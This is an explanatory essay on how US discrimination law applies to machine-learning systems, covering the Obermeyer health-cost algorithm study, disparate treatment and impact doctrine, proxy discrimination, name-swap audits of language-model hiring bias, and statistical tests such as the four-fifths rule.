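# Discrimination law and machine learning: what developers owe the people their systems affect

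## Who builds these systems, who is affected, and how a model comes to disadvantage a group

Discrimination law forbids employers, lenders, landlords and others to treat people worse because of a protected characteristic, which is a trait named in a statute, such as race, sex, age or disability. In many settings it also forbids rules that look neutral but disadvantage one group more than another without a good enough reason. Organisations now leave part of such decisions to machine-learning systems, which are programs that use records of past cases to estimate how a new case will turn out. Such a system can turn away Black tenants or older jobseekers at a higher rate than other people even if nobody who built or bought it intended this. It is then unclear who is legally responsible for the harm, and what the builders owe the people affected if no court would hold them liable.

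The developer is the person or company that designs, trains or sells the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses it to make or inform decisions, and the affected person is someone about whom it helps to decide. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) collects and analyses 15 US civil actions that involve all three. Rental applicants in Massachusetts, for instance, sued SafeRent Solutions, alleging that its tenant-screening program disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent was the developer and the landlords were the deployers. Job applicants brought a similar case against Workday, whose screening software employers use.

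Tenants apply to landlords and jobseekers to employers. They normally have no contract with the developer, and many could not name it. They therefore cannot bargain over the system's design, take their business elsewhere or sue the developer for breach of contract. Sometimes the developer and the deployer are the same, as when a bank builds its own lending model. Some affected people also have a contract with the deployer. In another of the 15 actions, the homeowners were State Farm policyholders who complained about how the insurer's algorithms selected claims for scrutiny.

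### How a model is trained

Suppose a developer sells a résumé screener to an employer. To build it, the developer gathers records of people hired in the past and chooses a target for the model to predict, such as whether a recruit will earn a good rating from a supervisor after a year. Each past case has a label, which is the recorded value of the target for that person, and a set of input features, such as years of experience, degree subject and previous job titles. In training, a computer searches for a rule that turns the features into numbers that match the labels as closely as possible across all the past cases, so nobody writes the rule by hand. The model can then use the rule to score new applicants, and the employer sets a cut-off above which applicants go forward to interview.

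Suppose 1,000 people apply, 600 from group A and 400 from group B, and the screener advances 180 from group A and 84 from group B. The selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the system advances, is 30% for group A and 21% for group B. At group A's rate, 120 members of group B would have reached an interview instead of 84. Such a gap can arise even if the developer never gave the model data on who belongs to which group.

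### Where the disparity comes from

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), a law-review article by a scholar of computing and a lawyer, gives an influential account of how this happens. The two presented the same analysis to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015). They commended employers for adopting the technology, because a formal procedure leaves less room for one manager's bias. But they objected to the belief that it would remove bias by itself, since a model is only as good as the data behind it.

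The choice of what a model predicts can disadvantage a group. An employer wants "good" staff, but records don't measure that directly, so someone must choose a recorded measure to stand in for it, and reasonable people will disagree about which to use. A screener trained to predict unbroken service, for example, would mark down women who had left jobs to raise children, while one trained to predict sales might not. Because people make this choice, Barocas and Selbst argue, designers can and must weigh its likely effect on protected groups from the outset.

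The labels may also be biased. If an employer used to reject graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on those hiring decisions will reproduce the pattern. A model trained on performance ratings will do the same if supervisors gave disabled staff lower marks for equal work. Training treats the labels as correct, and nothing else in the process would expose the error.

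Accurate labels do not help much if the sample is unrepresentative. If only a few of a firm's successful employees are older, and their backgrounds differ from those of the younger majority, the model will fit the majority and undervalue older applicants who would have done well. Coarse features can also disadvantage a group. A screener that relies on the reputation of an applicant's university will miss able people who studied at less prestigious ones, and members of some protected groups attend prestigious universities less often. More detailed information, such as a work sample, would identify these able applicants, but it costs more to collect than the name of a university.

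Proxies, which are permitted inputs that carry information about a protected characteristic, are harder to deal with because the model's predictions may be accurate. Evolv, a company that predicted staff turnover for employers, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of its best predictors. American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, so distance can also track race. Evolv therefore dropped the feature, though other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst concede that it is not obvious how strong a correlation with race must be to cause concern, or how useful a feature must be to excuse that correlation.

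Deleting one feature also helps little when many others carry the same information. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender whose model has no data on race but does have data on where applicants shop, where they bank and which census tract they live in. Segregation and unequal inherited wealth have shaped all three, so the model produces a racial disparity even though it works exactly as the lender intended.

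The last route is deliberate. An employer who wants to exclude a group could find an innocuous-looking feature that identifies its members and screen applicants on it. Barocas and Selbst call this masking. They thought it possible but less pressing than the accidental routes, because intent is already so hard to prove in employment cases that a prejudiced employer gains little from such an expensive way of hiding it.

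### A worked case: predicting cost in place of illness

Barocas and Selbst argued mostly from hypothetical employers. To find out which mechanism is at work in a real product, a researcher needs the inputs, the target and the later outcomes, which developers rarely release. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had all three for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), which examined a commercial program that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses and additional primary-care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind were applied to about 200 million people a year.

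The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The program calculated a risk score for each patient from a year of insurance claims data, using age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the care programme, and a doctor considered whether to enrol those above the 55th.

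The scores were supposed to reflect need, but Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. They had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia, and at the 97th percentile they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

The model disadvantaged Black patients because the developer had trained it to predict how much a patient would cost in the following year, not how ill the patient was. It predicted costs well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059, so an auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found little wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so scores that predicted spending accurately understated how ill Black patients were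 relative to White patients. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to treatment, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes to Black patients.

To isolate the effect of the target, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

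| Target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of the three would have been defensible. They differ by only a few percentage points in the costs and illness they capture, but the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first to the last.

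The researchers also simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used patients' actual later health, which could not have been known in advance, so the 26.7% in the table is closer to what a developer could have achieved at the time.

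When the researchers approached the developer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients of its own and confirmed that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the developer then tried a target that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, the parent of the developer Optum, on 25 October 2019. They told it to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it, Government Technology reported. The regulators called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. In a statement archived in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports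 on AI failures, Optum called the researchers' conclusion misleading, saying that the cost model was only one element in selecting patients and that the doctor's expertise was the most important.

The study's data on that defence do not support it well. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection at each score level would have given 18.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Selecting the sickest patients at each level, based on predicted health, would have given 26.9%. The bias's effect on patients' health is unknown, as the reporter Shraddha Chakradhar told PBS, but the likely harm is that sick patients missed follow-up care.

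Federal rules later put a duty on deployers. Section 92.210 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires covered health bodies to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to mitigate the risk of discrimination from their use. The cost model would have been covered only because it used age and sex. A tool built on diagnoses and spending alone might fall outside the rule and still produce the same disparity.

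Researchers still disagree about where the main responsibility lies. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, addresses the leaders of hospital groups, arguing that those who buy and monitor the tools have the most direct leverage over them. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) assigns duties to both hospital and developer. The hospital should have checked how places in the programme would be distributed relative to need. The developer, jointly with the hospital and under independent audit, should have asked before release what the cost target measured and for whom. The second view fits the facts better. A hospital could have noticed the disparity in its own records, but the developer chose the target, and changing it removed most of the bias.

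### The two kinds of discrimination

The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) explains that US law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and it requires intent. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without justification, whatever the intent. European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination in roughly the same way. On the published facts, the health-care algorithm would fall under disparate impact, because the model had no data on race and nothing suggests that its developer meant to exclude anyone.

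The main federal statutes each cover one area of life. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 governs employment, though a separate act covers age. The Fair Housing Act governs housing, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act governs lending. Title VI of the 1964 act forbids discrimination by race or national origin in programmes that take federal money, which include schools, transport and much of health care. All of these statutes prohibit disparate treatment, but they differ in how far they cover disparate impact. Coverage is firmest in employment, where the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971 and Congress later wrote it into the statute. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact at all, as Banks and colleagues record. Private plaintiffs cannot sue over disparate impact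 under Title VI, so a Black patient whom the cost model passed over would have had no claim under that statute based on the disparity alone.

Where a claim is available, the plaintiff must first identify a specific practice and show that it causes a substantial disparity. The defendant must then justify the practice, which in employment means showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need.

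The Congressional Research Service illustrates the steps with an employer who requires stockroom workers to be six feet tall. The rule excludes far more women than men. The employer answers that staff must reach the shelves, and the applicants reply that step stools would do. This argument is harder to start with a résumé screener, because the rule is not stated openly. The rejected members of group B can point to the gap between 21% and 30%, but a statistical disparity alone does not create liability. They would still have to show that the screener caused it.

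## Intentional discrimination when a model makes the choice

An applicant can prove disparate treatment from a single rejection, without statistics about a whole group, by showing that the employer rejected them "because of" a protected characteristic. Title VII uses those words for race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act uses them for age. Congress wrote both laws with human decisions in mind. A model has no motives of its own, so it is unclear whether its response to an applicant's race can satisfy the test.

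### What "because of" requires

The phrase "because of" is partly about causation. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about workers fired for being gay or transgender, the Supreme Court described the test for but-for causation as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. An employer that rejects a woman but would have hired an otherwise identical man has rejected her because of sex, even if it had other reasons too. Since 1991, a Title VII plaintiff has had to show only that the characteristic was a motivating factor, though an employer that would have made the same decision anyway can avoid damages. Age discrimination claims still require but-for causation.

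Intentional discrimination does not require hostility. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made female employees pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. In *Manhart* (1978) the Supreme Court held that this was sex discrimination, even though the generalisation was accurate. In *Johnson Controls* (1991) it ruled against a battery maker that barred women who could become pregnant from jobs involving lead, holding that the firm's protective purpose was no defence. A rule that names the protected characteristic is enough to establish intent, but if the rule does not name it, the plaintiff has to prove why the decision-maker adopted the rule.

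### Four ways a characteristic can affect a decision

Suppose an employer gives its screening model each applicant's race, and the model learns to score Black applicants lower. Two people with identical records then receive different scores because one of them is Black. This is disparate treatment, and after *Manhart* the employer cannot defend it by showing that race made the predictions more accurate. (Using race to reduce a disparity raises a separate dispute.)

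A person may also write the rule by hand. In *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued three linked companies that hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. It alleged that they had programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The EEOC (2023) announced a $365,000 settlement that September and said the software had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants. One of them had, in effect, carried out the *Bostock* test. According to the complaint, as HR Dive reported, the software rejected her immediately when she gave her real date of birth. About a day later she reapplied, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview.

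The settlement required anti-discrimination training and a new policy, and it barred iTutorGroup from asking applicants for their birth dates. If the company resumes hiring in the United States, it must interview the people it allegedly rejected because of age. Greenberg Traurig's *EEOC Secures First Workplace Artificial Intelligence Settlement*, a law firm's note, reports that the EEOC's chair, Charlotte Burrows, said an employer remains responsible when technology automates the discrimination. It also reports that iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing. No court ruled on the allegations. Although the note's title refers to artificial intelligence, the alleged rule was a fixed age limit that a person had entered, so the case did not test whether a model's behaviour can amount to intent.

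Masking, the deliberate use of a proxy, is also disparate treatment. A developer who drops the age field and rejects everyone who graduated before 1990 is deliberately using graduation year to discriminate by age. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) gives the standard historical example of redlining, in which financial firms refused to serve mainly Black neighbourhoods. Chien and colleagues point out that machine-learning papers often equate disparate treatment with the use of a protected variable. That definition is too narrow because it leaves out deliberate proxies.

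Whether a feature is a deliberate proxy for a protected trait depends on why the developer chose it. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a 62-year-old said his employer had fired him to stop his pension from vesting. The Supreme Court held that years of service are distinct from age, so an employer that acts on them does not necessarily discriminate by age. But it left open a claim against an employer that targets employees nearing a pension because it assumes they are older. A plaintiff who suspects that a developer deliberately used a proxy would therefore want the developer's emails and test records, which may show why the developer included the feature.

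Finally, the developer might supply hundreds of features, and a model trained on them might come to rely on graduation year because recent graduates earned better ratings in the employer's records. Older applicants could fare as badly as they did at iTutorGroup, but nobody would have decided to exclude them, so on the usual reading of the law they would have to rely on disparate impact.

### What counts as proxy discrimination

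Lawyers and computer scientists call both deliberate and accidental cases proxy discrimination, but they define the term differently. Prince and Schwarcz define it as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the firm at least partly because it does so. The harm may be useful because the firm wants to hurt the group, or because the protected characteristic predicts something the firm legitimately wants to know and the permitted data cannot capture more directly.

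They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic tests for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers. If the model had each applicant's genetic risk, membership would not improve its predictions, so the insurer is discriminating by proxy on genetic information. Black customers would probably pay more as well. Yet adding race to the model would leave membership just as predictive, as long as other data, such as income, account for racial differences in life expectancy. By this definition, the harm to Black customers is a disparate impact but not proxy discrimination by race.

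Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, breaks the idea into relationships between a protected characteristic *T*, a possible proxy *P* and the model's output *Ŷ*:

- Capacity is how accurately *P* can recreate *T*.
- Proxy use means that the value of *P* helps to determine *Ŷ*.
- Bottom-line impact means that *Ŷ* ends up associated with *T*.
- Capacity-induced use means that the model uses *P* because *P* can recreate *T*.

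Tschantz classifies Prince and Schwarcz's definition as capacity-induced use. Some other authors require only capacity to call a feature a proxy, while others require both capacity and use. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) looks for use in a program's intermediate calculations, so it can detect a proxy that the model has built from several inputs. Tschantz does not declare one definition correct, but warns that almost every feature has some capacity, so an auditor who required only capacity could accuse nearly any model.

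Whether commuting distance, which Evolv dropped from its turnover model, counts as a proxy for race depends on the definition. It has capacity because it can track race, and a model that relies on it also has proxy use. It meets Prince and Schwarcz's definition if it predicts turnover because Black staff leave more often for other reasons, such as how their managers treat them, but not if people with long commutes leave because they are tired of travelling. The model could produce identical scores in both cases.

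### Why deleting the characteristic does not remove its influence

A small calculation shows what happens when a developer removes a protected characteristic from the data. Suppose supervisors rate everyone's work at 70 out of 100, except that they take 10 points off staff from group B. Equal numbers of staff live in the East and West districts, and group B makes up 80% of the staff in the East and 20% in the West. A model given both group and district will predict 70 for group A and 60 for group B, regardless of district.

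Without the group data, the model's best prediction is each district's average, which is 62 for the East and 68 for the West. The model now uses district as a partial proxy for group membership, although living in the East does not make anyone worse at the job. The gap between the two groups' average scores falls from 10 points to 3.6, and members of group A in the East now lose points as well. If the developer adds features that together identify group B more accurately, the gap will grow back towards 10.

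District is a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's definition because it stops predicting ratings once group membership is back in the model. They argue that an AI will find such proxies whenever the law bars it from using a predictive characteristic and no permitted data can capture that predictive power more directly. Résumés contain many such proxies. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* discusses evidence from several fields that women and men write differently, and an employer could pick up on those differences even in a résumé without a name.

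Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, tested how much removing race and sex from a résumé achieves. They built 60,884 synthetic résumés for five occupations from US population statistics, so that names, addresses, education and experience varied with race and sex roughly as they do in reality. They then estimated how much of the effect of race or sex on a model's score passed through qualifications, how much through name and state of residence, and how much through neither. In 80 tests, the résumé did not state the characteristic or include a photograph, and in 49 of these some effect remained that neither route explained. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred the characteristic from the rest of the résumé. But their analysis merges variables with many possible values into broader groups, so part of the remaining effect may be a response to individual names.

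### Why US courts do not treat a correlated criterion as a racial one

Under the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), using a feature that stands in for race this well does not necessarily count as using race. The case concerned jury selection under the Equal Protection Clause, the constitutional guarantee that binds government. A Brooklyn prosecutor had excluded two bilingual Latino jurors, explaining that their answers and demeanour made him doubt they would accept the official translation of Spanish testimony. The defendant replied that in New York the ability to speak Spanish is closely tied to ethnicity.

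Four justices held that a reason is race-neutral if it rests on something other than race, according to the opinions on FindLaw. The prosecutor's criterion might well remove more Latinos, but it was racial only if he had adopted it for that purpose. A trial judge could still treat the disproportionate effect as evidence that the stated reason was a pretext. Justice O'Connor, concurring, wrote that a reason does not become racial "no matter how closely tied or significantly correlated to race" it is. Justice Stevens, dissenting, would have rejected an explanation that was merely a proxy for a discriminatory practice.

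Banks and colleagues infer from *Hernandez* that a model which reconstructs race from other data would probably not count as classifying people by race. The inference is reasonable, but the case concerned a prosecutor's conduct under the Constitution, not an employer's under Title VII. The four justices also left open whether language proficiency should be treated as a surrogate for race for some groups and in some places. Yu and colleagues go further than the case law when they call any disparity that arises through names or addresses impermissible under Title VII.

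Courts have not settled on a definition of a proxy. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* finds that they have accepted location and ancestry as proxies for race but rejected hairstyles strongly associated with Black people. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) proposes comparing the available decision tools and preferring the one whose features together are the weakest proxy for the protected characteristic. European law can treat the use of a criterion inseparable from a protected characteristic as direct discrimination. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) analyses this as a type of proxy discrimination.

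### Audits that change only the name

Researchers can test whether a language model responds to signs of race or sex by changing only the name on a résumé. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, 2025) used a variant of this method. Five models scored about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs, each with random qualifications and a random name that signalled race and sex. With so many résumés, the groups should have had the same average score if names made no difference, even though the résumés were not matched pairs.

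The effects were small but consistent. In an earlier version of the paper, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men on a 100-point scale, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. With a pass mark of 80, which about 35% of candidates reached, Black women's chance of passing was 1.7 percentage points higher than white men's, and Black men's was 1.4 points lower. The researchers' own summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), reports that all five models favoured women and most marked down Black men.

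Other audits have found bias in opposite directions. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) reported that three models preferred white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. The researchers suspect that this preference comes from the later stages of training, when developers try to correct bias.

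Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applications to real job postings and asked for a yes-or-no decision on a telephone interview. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. For 13 of the models, they also compared male with female names. The table gives some of the gaps in percentage points, and positive figures mean the model favoured white or male names.

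| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

No model released in 2024 or later significantly favoured white or male names. The largest racial gap among them, in Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B, was 3.01 points in favour of Black names. For comparison, a field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large US companies had found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white names.

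GPT-3.5 favoured women in An and colleagues' experiment and men in this one. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, and one asked for a score while the other asked for a yes-or-no answer. An employer therefore cannot assume that a published audit shows even the direction of the model's bias under the employer's own instructions.

Averages also hide differences in individual decisions. GPT-3.5-turbo's answer changed with the name in 1,396 pairs, favouring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. Among the later models, the number of changed pairs ranged from 547 to 3,643, so even a model with no significant average gap gave different answers within hundreds of otherwise identical pairs. Under disparate treatment law, an employer cannot excuse rejecting one person because of race by showing that it favoured someone else of the same race. But a single changed pair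 does not prove that race was the cause, since names also suggest age and social class, and a model may react to a particular name for no clear reason.

These tests show even less about the systems employers use. Gao and colleagues gave every model the same short instruction and switched off step-by-step reasoning in the newer OpenAI models. A commercial screener may have different instructions, further training on an employer's records, or no access to names. A screener without access to names would automatically pass a name test but could still use every other proxy on the résumé.

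The position in which a product presents a candidate can affect a model's choice more than the candidate's name. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman in 54.8% of comparisons between a man and a woman, but 92.8% of the time it chose the candidate in its favoured position. Human review does not reliably correct a biased recommendation. In a University of Washington study, 528 people chose candidates with the help of a simulated AI, and their choices mirrored its racial bias.

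### Can a model commit disparate treatment without human intent?

Suppose, even so, that an audit of a deployed screener shows that it responds to race itself. One can argue as follows that its user has committed disparate treatment:

Premise 1: An employer breaks Title VII if it rejects an applicant because of race.

Premise 2: It does so whenever race is a but-for cause of the rejection.

Premise 3: The screener rejected this applicant but would have advanced the same application from someone of another race.

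Premise 4: An employer that lets a screener reject applicants makes those rejections its own.

Conclusion: The employer rejected this applicant because of race, although no person meant it to.

The first premise restates the statute, and the fourth matches Burrows's position on automated decisions. The third depends on evidence, which is easier to obtain from software than from people. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, point out that an algorithm, unlike a manager's judgement, can be rerun with altered inputs. They make this point about disparate impact, but it applies here too.

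The second premise is the doubtful one, because it leaves out intent. Banks and colleagues cite the view that machines are incapable of intent because intent is an expression of human will. Prince and Schwarcz likewise assume that an AI cannot discriminate intentionally without a human. *Bostock* does not remove the difficulty, since the employers in that case knew why they were dismissing people. If intent must be human, an employer that bought a screener in good faith and did not know that it responded to race had no discriminatory intent, whatever caused the rejection.

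A defender of the argument can cite *Manhart*. The pension department's mortality tables had no intent either, but the department intended to apply them, just as an employer intends to apply its screener. The comparison is imperfect because the department knew that its tables distinguished men from women. It becomes much closer once the employer learns from an audit what the screener does and keeps using it.

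The employer might then rely on *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), in which the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for veterans although legislators knew that it would exclude many women. The Court held that discriminatory purpose means acting because of an effect, not merely in spite of it. But the preference depended on military service, a neutral criterion. If changing only an applicant's race changes the screener's answer, the employer has no neutral criterion to cite for that rejection.

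The argument is therefore persuasive against an employer that knows its screener responds to race, but weak against one that has no reason to suspect it. It does not apply to a model that uses postcodes or shopping habits as a proxy for race and has no other information about race. Changing the applicant's race but not those inputs would not change the score, so the third premise would be false.

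## Proving and measuring a disparate impact

A rejected applicant has to rely on disparate impact when the exclusion was unintentional. The doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a Supreme Court case about a dispute at a North Carolina power station.

Until 1965 the Duke Power Company openly segregated its Dan River plant. Black staff worked only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new recruits to those departments to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a high-school diploma. Existing staff who wanted to move out of the Labor Department needed a diploma or, from that September, had to pass a general intelligence test and a mechanical comprehension test. The pass marks were close to the national median for high-school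 graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

Thirteen of the plant's 14 Black employees sued. The appeals court allowed the requirements because it saw no discriminatory purpose behind them. The company had even paid two-thirds of the cost of high-school courses for staff without diplomas. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It held that Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices, and that good intent does not excuse tests that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure ability to do the job. White employees without diplomas who were hired before the requirement had continued to do the work well and earn promotions. The company had never studied whether the diploma or the tests predicted performance.

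The Court had only rough evidence of a disparity, with no count of who had applied at Dan River and who had failed. It cited the 1960 census, in which 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school, and an earlier EEOC case in which 58% of white people and 6% of Black people passed a set of tests that included the two at issue. These gaps were so large that a finer measure was unnecessary. Few disparities in software are this obvious, and courts now expect the plaintiff to identify a particular practice, measure the disparity and show that the practice caused it.

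### A particular practice that causes the disparity

In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), the plaintiffs wanted to sue on behalf of about 1.5 million women over pay and promotion decisions that local managers had made largely at their own discretion. The Supreme Court accepted that a system of discretion can sometimes support a disparate impact claim, but it refused to let the women sue as a single class. They had shown an overall gap between men and women without identifying a "specific employment practice" that tied their claims together. The Court contrasted their case with one in which workers had all taken the same biased test, and noted that Wal-Mart had no companywide test or evaluation method. A résumé screener that scores every applicant looks much more like such a test than like managers' discretion. The ruling decided only whether the women could sue together, not whether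 Wal-Mart had broken the law.

The causation requirement has become stricter in housing. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, a Dallas non-profit challenged how a state agency distributed tax credits for low-income housing. The Supreme Court (2015) held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, but that a claim based on statistics fails unless the plaintiff can point to a policy that causes the disparity. It called this a "robust causality requirement" and said it protects defendants from liability for racial disparities "they did not create". The Court feared that without this safeguard, landlords and developers might adopt racial quotas to avoid being sued.

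The case went back to the federal trial court for the Northern District of Texas, which found in 2016 that the plaintiff had not proved even this first step. It said the new burden was "materially different (and more onerous)" than the one it had applied before. The same organisation later sued Dallas landlords who refused tenants with federal housing vouchers. In *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co* (2019), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the claim's pretrial dismissal because the complaint did not allege robust causation. Morris-Sammons (2025), in *Pleading for Housing Justice*, objects that courts now analyse disparate impact without the history of segregation that explains it.

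The word "create" is hard to apply when the practice is a model. A lender whose model turns down more Black applicants can reply that the gap comes from differences in credit history, which the lender did not create. But the same reply would have defeated the workers in *Griggs*. The Court ruled for them even though it traced the gap in test results to North Carolina's segregated schools, which Duke Power did not run. Since the 2015 opinion relies on *Griggs* throughout, the better reading is that a policy causes a disparity when it turns an existing difference between groups into rejections. The voucher case suggests that housing plaintiffs cannot count on courts to adopt that reading.

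### Two ways to measure the gap

The screener described earlier advanced 180 of 600 applicants from group A and 84 of 400 from group B, which gives selection rates of 30% and 21%. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 21/30, or 0.70. This is below 0.80, so the gap counts as evidence of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule.

A significance test estimates how easily a gap could arise by chance. A fixed scoring model normally gives the same applicant the same score each time, so the chance lies in who happened to apply. The usual calculation is

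z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, s is the rate for everyone together, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. For the screener, s is 264/1,000, or 26.4%. The bottom line of the fraction comes to about 0.028, and dividing the gap of 0.09 by it gives a z of about 3.2. If the model had no tendency to favour either group, a gap this large in either direction would turn up fewer than two times in 1,000. Courts usually look for a z of about 2, which corresponds to one time in 20.

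The two measures agree about the screener, but they can disagree in either direction:

| Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Ratio of rates | z | Below four-fifths? | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 of 600 (30%) | 84 of 400 (21%) | 0.70 | 3.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 18 of 60 (30%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 0.67 | 1.1 | Yes | No |
| 18,000 of 60,000 (30%) | 11,200 of 40,000 (28%) | 0.93 | 6.8 | No | Yes |

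The small employer in the second row has the lowest ratio, but advancing four more people from group B would have made the two rates equal, so chance could easily explain the gap. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap in the third row, where 800 more people from group B would have been interviewed at group A's rate. Software used by thousands of employers produces numbers like those in the third row, so a developer who checks only the ratio can miss a disparity that affects many people.

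Investigators often add a regression to compare applicants who are alike in other respects. New York's Department of Financial Services used one after customers complained that the Apple Card treated women worse. According to Chien and colleagues, the department reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, and the bank could trace each decision behind a complaint to factors such as income, debt and missed payments. But a model's score depends entirely on its inputs, so a sufficiently flexible regression that controls for all of them will show no additional effect of sex or race, even if several inputs are proxies for either. Investigators therefore have to decide which controls are legitimate before they can learn anything about disparate impact from the regression.

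### Why the four-fifths rule is only a guideline

The EEOC and other federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978, in their *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. They said at the time that it was "not a legal definition of discrimination". The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), advice on hiring software that the agency has since taken off its website, repeated the point and called the test a rule of thumb, useful for drawing a first inference and for prompting an employer to look further. Smaller gaps may matter if the employer makes many selections, or if its reputation has discouraged members of a group from applying.

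Specialists sometimes overstate the authority of the four-fifths rule. Chien and colleagues write that the Supreme Court endorsed it in *Griggs*, but federal agencies adopted it seven years after that decision. Title VII contains no percentage, so the planned withdrawal of the guidelines that contain the rule would not change the statutory test.

*Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) showed the weakness of the rule. Black police officers, a former cadet and a job applicant challenged a drug test that used hair samples. According to JD Supra's *Case Alleging That Hair Follicle Drug Testing Has Disparate Impact on African-Americans*, their experts testified that Black hair, especially after some cosmetic treatments, is more likely to absorb contaminants from its surroundings. The pass rates of Black and white officers differed by about one percentage point. The trial court thought the difference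 was too small to matter in practice, but the appeals court, the First Circuit, held that the officers had proved a disparate impact.

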